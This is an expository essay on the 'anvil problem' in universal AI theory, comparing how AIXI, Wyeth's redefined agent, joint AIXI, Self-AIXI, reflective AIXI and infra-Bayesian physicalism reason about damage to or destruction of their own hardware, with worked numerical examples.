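The post claims less than its title might suggest. Wyeth says his argument is solid only if someone has physically built a very good approximation of AIXI. Engineers would have to show it data about the outside world and tamper with its hardware harmlessly before giving it powerful actuators. Even then, it could not literally believe that its choices depend on its computer. It would only work out when the computer fails to carry them out. It could learn this from interference with its own performance, but perhaps not from noticing that computers exist. He also thinks it can't draw conclusions from its own existence as an observer (anthropic reasoning), though he isn't sure this matters in practice. He accepts that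 an agent using the ordinary way of filling the gap may eventually destroy itself.

A real machine would only approximate AIXI's action, and would get closer with more computing power. Looking back, it might class its earlier, cruder choices as corrupted and conclude that more computing power means less corruption. Wyeth could not prove that this happens, because the approximations may not converge stably. One commenter argued that such an agent could foresee the effects of losing computing power but not of gaining a lot of it, since it can't work out what a much cleverer version of itself would do. Wyeth agreed that increases may be harder to understand, and said it is an open problem whether his version can pursue more computing power.

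Most of the other objections were about pain. Commenters pointed out that people who can't feel pain have blinded themselves, jumped off roofs and lost feet to untreated sores. Wyeth agreed that some substitute for pain seems wise, and that without one engineers would have to keep AIXI from hurting itself while it learned. But he maintained that a sufficiently smart agent trained as he describes would protect its hardware without pain sensors, probably with the help of a few other tricks. He answered the complaint that nobody could explain to AIXI what its body is by saying that nobody has to. Someone must specify the reward signal anyway, and it can include pain signals from the robot's sensors.

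Fox's wiki entry on the anvil problem now includes a cautious version of the claim, that a careful redefinition of off-policy behaviour may patch the problem in practice. Wyeth first titled his 2025 survey of objections "Rebuttals for ~all criticisms of AIXI", but later called the title a drastic overstatement. He now considers many of the criticisms roughly correct but not formal enough. He still expects some "embarrassingly small modification" to overcome the problems of embeddedness or at least patch them. One candidate is the redefinition of off-policy behaviour. Another is an agent that predicts its own actions, such as Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues describe in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*.

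### Partial damage and total destruction

The redefined agent can learn only from damage that is partial and temporary. The damage has to change its actions while the percepts continue, and an intact machine has to recompute afterwards what the agent would have done. This recomputation also requires the true percepts. If the magnet changes the stored percepts instead of the actions, the agent reconstructs the wrong history, and the theorem no longer applies because it assumes that the policy receives the true percepts.

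If the anvil destroys the computer but spares the sensors, the motors receive only the idle signal. The theorem covers this distortion even though nothing is left to choose actions, because the corrupted actions no longer depend on what the agent would have chosen. An agent that gives enough weight to this distortion will value the anvil correctly. If the anvil also destroys the sensors, the percepts stop. The agent already valued that outcome as zero reward forever, and the redefinition doesn't change this.

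In both cases the agent has to reach its conclusion beforehand, by extending what it learned from the magnet to an event it has never observed. Wyeth suitably hedges this step, writing that harmless tampering "suggests a serious risk" of permanent interference, "possibly" with no reward ever again. His repair removes an obstacle that no amount of evidence could remove for ordinary AIXI. P4 remains because the agent must still give enough weight to the hypotheses under which the anvil is ruinous before it falls.

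## Variants that predict their own actions

Wyeth's repair leaves AIXI's hypotheses unchanged. A more drastic repair drops the percept-only form (P1) and has each hypothesis predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Such a hypothesis can describe a robot that presses the better button until a hammer hits its computer and the worse button from then on, or one that stops sending actions after the hit.

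Whether predicting its own actions keeps the agent away from the hammer depends on how it uses those predictions when it plans, and some of the best-developed proposals don't use them for planning.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, joint AIXI. They say that people usually assumed it would fail, without proving so. It takes Solomonoff's mixture for sequences, here written $\xi_U$, and applies it to the whole history $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$, as though a single program were writing the actions and the percepts. To predict a percept, it divides:

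$$\xi_U(e_t \mid h a_t) = \frac{\xi_U(h a_t e_t)}{\xi_U(h a_t)} = \sum_i w_i(h a_t)\, \nu_i(e_t \mid h a_t), \qquad w_i(h a_t) = \frac{w_i\, \nu_i(h a_t)}{\xi_U(h a_t)}.$$

(Wyeth and Hutter's formula for $w_i(h a_t)$ leaves out the prior weight $w_i$, which must be a slip because the sum is wrong without it.) Joint AIXI is the agent that plans optimally with these predictions.

The agent's own action now changes the weights of its models. Suppose a robot has two joint models with equal weight. In one, the robot is intact and sends "work" with probability 0.9 and "idle" with probability 0.1. In the other, it is broken and the probabilities are reversed. If the robot sends "idle", the weight of the broken model rises from 0.5 to 0.9 before any percept arrives, whereas AIXI's weights would not change.

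In a joint model, the agent's policy no longer cancels out of the update, so the agent can detect changes to its choices. If a weak magnet makes the computer press the worse button for a few cycles, models in which magnets have this effect predict the recorded actions better than the others do, so they gain weight. Joint AIXI can learn this from its actual history, without recomputing what it would have done.

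A drawback of joint AIXI is that it treats an action as evidence about everything else in the same model. Wyeth and Hutter call this a kind of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it, whereas causal decision theory judges an action only by its effects. Wyeth and Hutter also define a mixture that splits each joint model into an action part and a percept part, then weighs the models by their percept predictions alone. This mixture gives every percept sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives it, and at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it. But an agent using it would not learn what joint AIXI learns from the magnet, because the new mixture does not count actions as evidence.

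### An environment that copies the action

Joint AIXI can fail to learn even very simple environments. One example is an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, and no observations, in which the reward always equals the action. AIXI's mixture learns this whatever actions are taken, because the hypothesis that the reward equals the action starts with positive weight and always predicts the reward correctly.

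Without normalisation, $\xi_U$ may never learn that every even-numbered bit in a string repeats the one before it. Theorem 6, which Wyeth and Hutter take from earlier work by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, shows that it fails on some such string, which must be incomputable.

The odd-numbered bits can be read as actions and the even-numbered bits as rewards. In infinitely many cycles, joint AIXI's mixture gives the correct reward a probability below some fixed number $c < 1$. The probability of the whole reward sequence is the product over all cycles, so it tends to 0 (Theorem 7). If $c$ is 0.9, the product is below 0.00003 after a hundred such cycles. AIXI's mixture gives the same rewards a probability at least as large as the weight of the copying environment, so no fixed fraction of AIXI's mixture is a lower bound for joint AIXI's (Theorem 8). Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the reverse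 bound fails too.

Having an agent predict its own actions can make it worse at predicting rewards, as a toy class with two models shows. Model A correctly predicts that the reward always copies the action, but it treats the actions as coin flips, so it gives each cycle a probability of 0.5. Model B predicts each action with probability 0.9 and the correct reward with probability 0.6, so it gives each cycle a probability of 0.54. The odds of B over A grow by 8% every cycle, and the probability that the agent gives to the correct reward falls towards 0.6.

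If B is computable, the universal class also contains a model that combines B's actions with A's rewards, and this model overtakes both. The theorem therefore needs a case where the class lacks such a model. This can happen because, as Wyeth and Hutter note, the conditional probabilities of a lower semicomputable semimeasure need not be lower semicomputable.

Theorems 6 to 8 are about prediction when an adversary chooses the actions, so they don't establish that joint AIXI behaves badly, let alone that it destroys itself. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because joint AIXI's actions don't come from its own hypotheses, and they found no useful guarantee about those actions. Joint AIXI might never produce an adversarial sequence. In the copying environment, the best policy is to play 1 forever. The resulting history of 1s is computable, so $\xi_U$ learns to predict it.

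Solomonoff normalisation restores a learning guarantee. The normalised mixture learns to predict any bits that a program can select and compute from the preceding bits, no matter how an adversary chooses the rest (Theorem 10). Normalised joint AIXI therefore learns any deterministic, lower semicomputable environment under any actions, as long as the percepts never stop (Theorem 11). Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to stochastic environments, but the question is open.

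The condition that percepts never stop matters for the anvil problem because normalisation removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as the probability of death. The known guarantee therefore applies to an agent that assigns no probability to its history ending. The agent can still predict a dead screen or an endless run of idle signals, because both consist of ordinary symbols.

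### What the planner does with its self-model

Meulemans and colleagues develop the joint approach in much more detail. They call a joint model a universe and write $\rho$ for the agent's mixture of universes. The part of $\rho$ that predicts the next action is the agent's self-model.

Their embedded Bayes-optimal agent, here called the full planner, replaces the self-model with a candidate policy, computes that policy's value from $\rho$'s percept predictions, and picks the policy with the highest value. They state that this agent ignores its self-model when it plans. Joint AIXI plans the same way. Both agents drop P1 but keep P2, the assumption that the agent will still be there in every later cycle to choose well.

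Their one-step planner instead maximises

$$Q_\rho(h, a) = \sum_e \rho(e \mid h a)\big[(1-\gamma)\, r + \gamma V_\rho(h a e)\big],$$

where $V_\rho$ is the value the agent expects if its later actions are the ones its self-model predicts. A $k$-step planner maximises over the present action and the next $k-1$, and leaves the rest to the self-model.

The hammer example separates these agents. The better button pays 0.8 and the worse one 0.2, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and in the present cycle only, hitting the computer pays 1. Let $q$ be the weight, given the blow, on universes where the computer always picks the worse button afterwards. On the others it goes on picking the better one. The one-step planner values the blow at

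$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \big(0.2\,q + 0.8\,(1-q)\big) = 0.82 - 0.54\,q,$$

and refuses it when $q > 1/27$. This is the same threshold that Wyeth's redefined agent had. The full planner values the blow at 0.82 for every $q$ below 1, and takes it.

A two-step planner loses the one-step planner's caution because it chooses the next action itself and can consider pressing the better button after the blow. The agent never presses that button in the damaged universes, so updating on the planned action rules those universes out. The self-model then predicts the better button from then on, and the value returns to 0.82. The agent thus treats its plan to choose well as a way to avoid brain damage, which fits Meulemans and colleagues' remark that their agents act as if their actions decide which universe they live in.

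A causal version would not update on an action that it only plans. With $q = 0.9$, a two-step planner of that sort would value the blow at

$$0.1 + 0.09 \times 0.8 + 0.81 \times 0.26 \approx 0.38$$

and leave the hammer alone. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential version for other reasons. It allows new forms of cooperation between similar agents, and it fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support causal interventions.

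### When no further action comes

A joint model can also represent a history that ends before an action. In a footnote, Meulemans and colleagues interpret action probabilities that sum to less than 1 as meaning that the agent may fail to act, and they assume that an agent that fails to act has ceased to exist. They interpret percept probabilities that sum to less than 1 as meaning that the world may end, which would also end the agent. An agent of this type can therefore directly represent the end of its own actions, which AIXI can't.

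The full planner ignores the possibility that it will never act again. In the anvil example, working gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle and smashing gives a reward of 1 once. Let $q$ now be the weight on universes where the reward of 1 arrives and no action ever follows. The planner assumes that it takes some next action, which rules these universes out. The effect is the same as applying Solomonoff normalisation at every action.

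| How the agent plans | Value of the hammer blow | Value of a smash after which no action follows |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner, including joint AIXI | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Two-step planner | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| One-step planner | 0.82 − 0.54q | 0.55 − 0.45q |
| Needed to deter the agent | below 0.8 | below 0.5 |

The values in the first two rows hold for every $q$ below 1. The one-step planner avoids the smash when $q > 1/9$.

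Whether the full planner ignores the anvil also depends on exactly where the program stops. If it stops one symbol earlier, before the percept that carries the reward, the missing probability falls on a percept. The planner then counts it in full and values the smash at $0.55(1-q)$, as AIXI would. A robot that dies just before its next percept therefore avoids the smash when $q > 1/11$, while one that dies just after that percept ignores the risk entirely.

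Wyeth and Hutter let an agent choose a policy with gaps, but the agent had no reason to leave a gap. In the one-step planner, the agent instead uses its self-model to predict whether it will have a gap, regardless of what it would prefer.

### Self-AIXI

The one-step plan comes from Self-AIXI, an agent introduced by Catt and colleagues. Self-AIXI keeps two separate mixtures, one over policies and one over environments. Actions change the policy weights, and percepts change the environment weights.

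Self-AIXI's policy mixture can represent altered choice. A policy is a function of the history, which includes any hammer blow, so one of the policies can be "press the better button until a blow, then the worse one". If the designer includes policies that may fail to act, Self-AIXI can also represent the end of its actions. Because it plans one step ahead and relies on its policy mixture for later steps, it drops P2 both in its formal definition and in practice.

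A full planner would gain nothing from a self-model of this kind. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if a full planner's beliefs about its policy and its environment are independent, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent with no self-model. Wyeth and Hutter show a similar result for universal mixtures. If a joint mixture pairs every agent program with every environment program independently, its percept predictions equal AIXI's up to a constant factor, so a full planner using that mixture treats anvils as AIXI does.

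The main theoretical result about Self-AIXI is that it can come to perform as well as a full planner under two assumptions. The first is that its policy class contains the optimal policy. The second, called "sensibly off-policy", concerns the gap between the value of planning optimally from some point and the value that the self-model predicts from there. Roughly, the largest gap that any action could lead to must not much exceed the gap after the action the agent takes.

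This assumption fails in the hammer example. Suppose the self-model assigns probability 1 to the blow doing lasting damage. After the blow, the optimal value is 0.8 and the self-model's value is 0.2, a gap of 0.6. After pressing the better button, both values are 0.8 and there is no gap. If hammers keep coming within reach, the condition keeps failing. But the "optimal" 0.8 after the blow is the value that P2 wrongly assumes, and the agent is right not to match it. Meulemans and colleagues report that the condition is false for Solomonoff mixtures in their framework, and that no one has proved it for any natural class.

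The condition is unnecessary if the agent's planning horizon $k$ grows without limit. The agent then approaches the full planner, including the full planner's assumption that it will always exist to choose its actions.

### Putting the agent in its own hypothesis class

A self-model is most useful if it comes to match what the agent does. The convergence theorem for joint mixtures requires a grain of truth, which means that the class must contain the universe that combines the real agent with the real environment. AIXI lacks a grain of truth in worlds that contain a second AIXI. Joint AIXI probably lacks one in every world, because every world includes its policy, which is probably not lower semicomputable.

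Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a way around this with reflective oracles. An oracle is a black box that a program can consult and that may answer questions no program could. A reflective oracle takes a machine, an input and a number $p$, and answers whether the machine outputs 1 on that input with a probability above $p$. The machine may itself consult the same oracle. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly $p$. Here it answers yes or no with equal probability, so the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

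Reflective AIXI is AIXI with machines of this kind as its hypotheses. A machine with the oracle can carry out an optimal policy for such a class, so the class can contain worlds with other reflective AIXIs in them. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach. The agent's own actions are now within its class, so it need not treat them as an adversary's. Some reflective oracle is also computable in the limit, which gives a randomised algorithm that approximates the agent better the longer it runs. Wyeth and Hutter see a serious limitation in that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computation, which leaves it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

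The original reflective AIXI has better hypotheses about other AIXIs, but this helps with the anvil problem less than one might hope. Meulemans and colleagues class it with the decoupled agents because its hypotheses are still environments and its planner still maximises in every later cycle. P1 and P2 both still apply to it. It can represent its motors being cut off, as AIXI can, but not a change in how it chooses actions.

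The oracle also makes P3 true. When a machine consults its input and never answers, the reflective oracle must divide the missing probability between 0 and 1, and neither simplicity nor evidence constrains how it does so. Every hypothesis becomes a measure under which percepts never stop. Suppose a program outputs nothing after the smash, and the oracle fills in the same reward for every later cycle. The agent then plans as it would for a dead screen with that reward. In the anvil example, if the reward is 0.5 or more, programs that stop producing output no longer deter the agent. Programs that explicitly print a dead screen are unaffected, so a reflective AIXI can still be cautious, but not because of programs that stop producing output.

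Meulemans and colleagues offer an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers only whether the mixture's own probability for a given bit, after a given history, is above $p$. The definition is circular because the mixture averages over machines that can consult the oracle. Their main theorem on the subject is that a consistent solution exists for every lower semicomputable universal prior. This oracle does not fill in missing probability, so universes can end before an action or before a percept.

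In exchange, each machine must fix in advance how many times it will query the oracle before writing its next bit. This rules out optimal planning over an infinite horizon but still allows $k$-step planning. All agents that share the oracle must also share one prior. A designer concerned with the anvil problem might accept the first restriction, given how the full planner treats the hammer.

When the grain of truth holds, the predictions of $\rho$ converge to the truth with probability 1, for actions as well as percepts. The proof can be extended to universes that end if we add a symbol, $\bot$, that repeats forever once the history has stopped. This symbol is the death-percept of Martin and colleagues, except that it can also take the place of an action. The theorem offers limited reassurance, because every hypothesis agrees that $\bot$ comes next on a history that has ended, which makes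 the agent's predictions perfect from the moment it dies. Like AIXI's, the theorem also doesn't cover untried actions, so an agent that never touches the hammer may always be wrong about what the hammer would do.

### Learning from a twin's accident

Bensinger pointed out that people learn they are mortal by watching others die, but said that AIXI could not learn this from other AIXIs. Joint beliefs are the best answer to this objection so far, because they let an agent treat what happens to one machine as evidence about another.

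Suppose an agent shares a room with another robot of the same make and gives weight to three possible universes: hammers harm neither robot (0.98), hammers ruin the judgement of both (0.018), or hammers ruin only the other robot's judgement (0.002). A hammer falls on the other robot, which picks the worse button from then on. This rules out the first universe and raises the weight of the second to 0.9. If the agent plans only one step ahead, it now values hitting its own computer at about 0.33 instead of 0.81.

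Suppose Self-AIXI starts with the same beliefs, but holds them separately for its policy and its environment. The accident is a percept, so Self-AIXI learns from it that hammers ruin the other robot. The weight it gives to its own policy being vulnerable stays at 0.018, which is below 1/27, so it picks up the hammer.

Meulemans and colleagues measure this kind of link between agent and environment by what they call the degree of functional similarity. For a universe $\lambda$ made up of a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$, it is

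$$S(\lambda, w) = \log \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\, w(\nu)}.$$

In the universe where hammers ruin both robots, $w(\lambda)$ and $w(\pi)$ are both 0.018 and $w(\nu)$ is 0.02, so the similarity is $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits. The bound on the agent's total prediction error in that universe is $-\log_2 w(\lambda)$, about 5.8 bits. For the agent with separate beliefs it is 11.4 bits. (These are upper limits, and the authors warn that the actual errors may not differ by as much. In universes where the robots are less alike than the prior suggests, joint beliefs do worse.)

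The weights in this example are invented, but a simplicity prior does favor a shared program for two similar robots, because one program is shorter than two. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always links the agent to its environment to some degree. They are interested in cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice will cooperate. Learning from a twin's accident requires only the predictive part of this reasoning, which is much less controversial than the decision theory.

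Meulemans and colleagues do not prove that an agent that predicts its own actions would avoid the anvil. Their list of what a theory of embedded intelligence should cover explicitly excludes policies that the agent or the environment modifies. The hypothesis class does include these cases, since one program can run the agent's procedure until the anvil hits and a damaged version afterwards. But their results about good behaviour assume that the agent keeps following its procedure, and they name safe self-modification as an open problem.

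### Agents that the world computes

All these agents are still separate from the world in one respect, because their definitions assume that the decision procedure runs. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) drops this assumption. It proposes a measure of intelligence for agents whose environment computes them, can modify them, and limits their computation time and memory. The measure combines Legg's, which scores agents across environments, with Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which defines the optimal agent as the best program a given machine can run.

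Neither P1 nor P2 holds here. If an anvil overwrites the bits that make up the agent, the next action comes from whatever is then on the environment's tape, or there is no next action. The measure scores the outcome regardless of whether the agent believed it could die, so a program that expects to survive the anvil and one that is curious about it get the same low score if the anvil destroys both.

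That describes the problem completely but gives little help with solving it. AIXI's definition specifies how to form beliefs and choose actions, while Orseau and Ring's formal measure scores bit patterns without specifying how to find the ones that do well. Wyeth and Hutter's complaint that the framework assumes too little is fair on this point. The framework also has no learning guarantee for a particular agent comparable to those for AIXI or the embedded Bayesian agents.

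Infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to keep beliefs while removing the boundary. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed it with Alexander Appel, explained it on Filan's podcast in the episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Its hypotheses describe the world from a bird's-eye view instead of predicting the agent's percepts, so it drops P1. The agent knows its own source code, searches each hypothetical world for places where that code is running, and expects to see the inputs that the code receives there. Its actions therefore end when the code stops running, and Kosoy treats modification as a special case of destruction. The agent plans for the worst case over a set of probability distributions, as it would under the cautious rule for missing probability. Kosoy's account in the episode is informal and includes no theorem about an agent and its anvil.

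Kosoy's main argument for the change bears on P4. She gives the example of a towel thrown over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. For a Cartesian agent, "physics changes when all pixels are black" is a simple hypothesis, because the condition is short to state in terms of percepts. A physicist would find it absurd, since it would make the laws of nature depend on one camera. The same reasoning applies to the anvil. In a language of percepts, the event "something crushes the chip that runs this program" takes a long description, and a hypothesis in which it ends everything is penalized for that length. In a language of physics, the chip is one object among many, and a hypothesis needs no special rule for the anvil to break it. The remaining complexity comes from locating the agent within the physical world, and Kosoy's agent is given its own source code with no complexity penalty.
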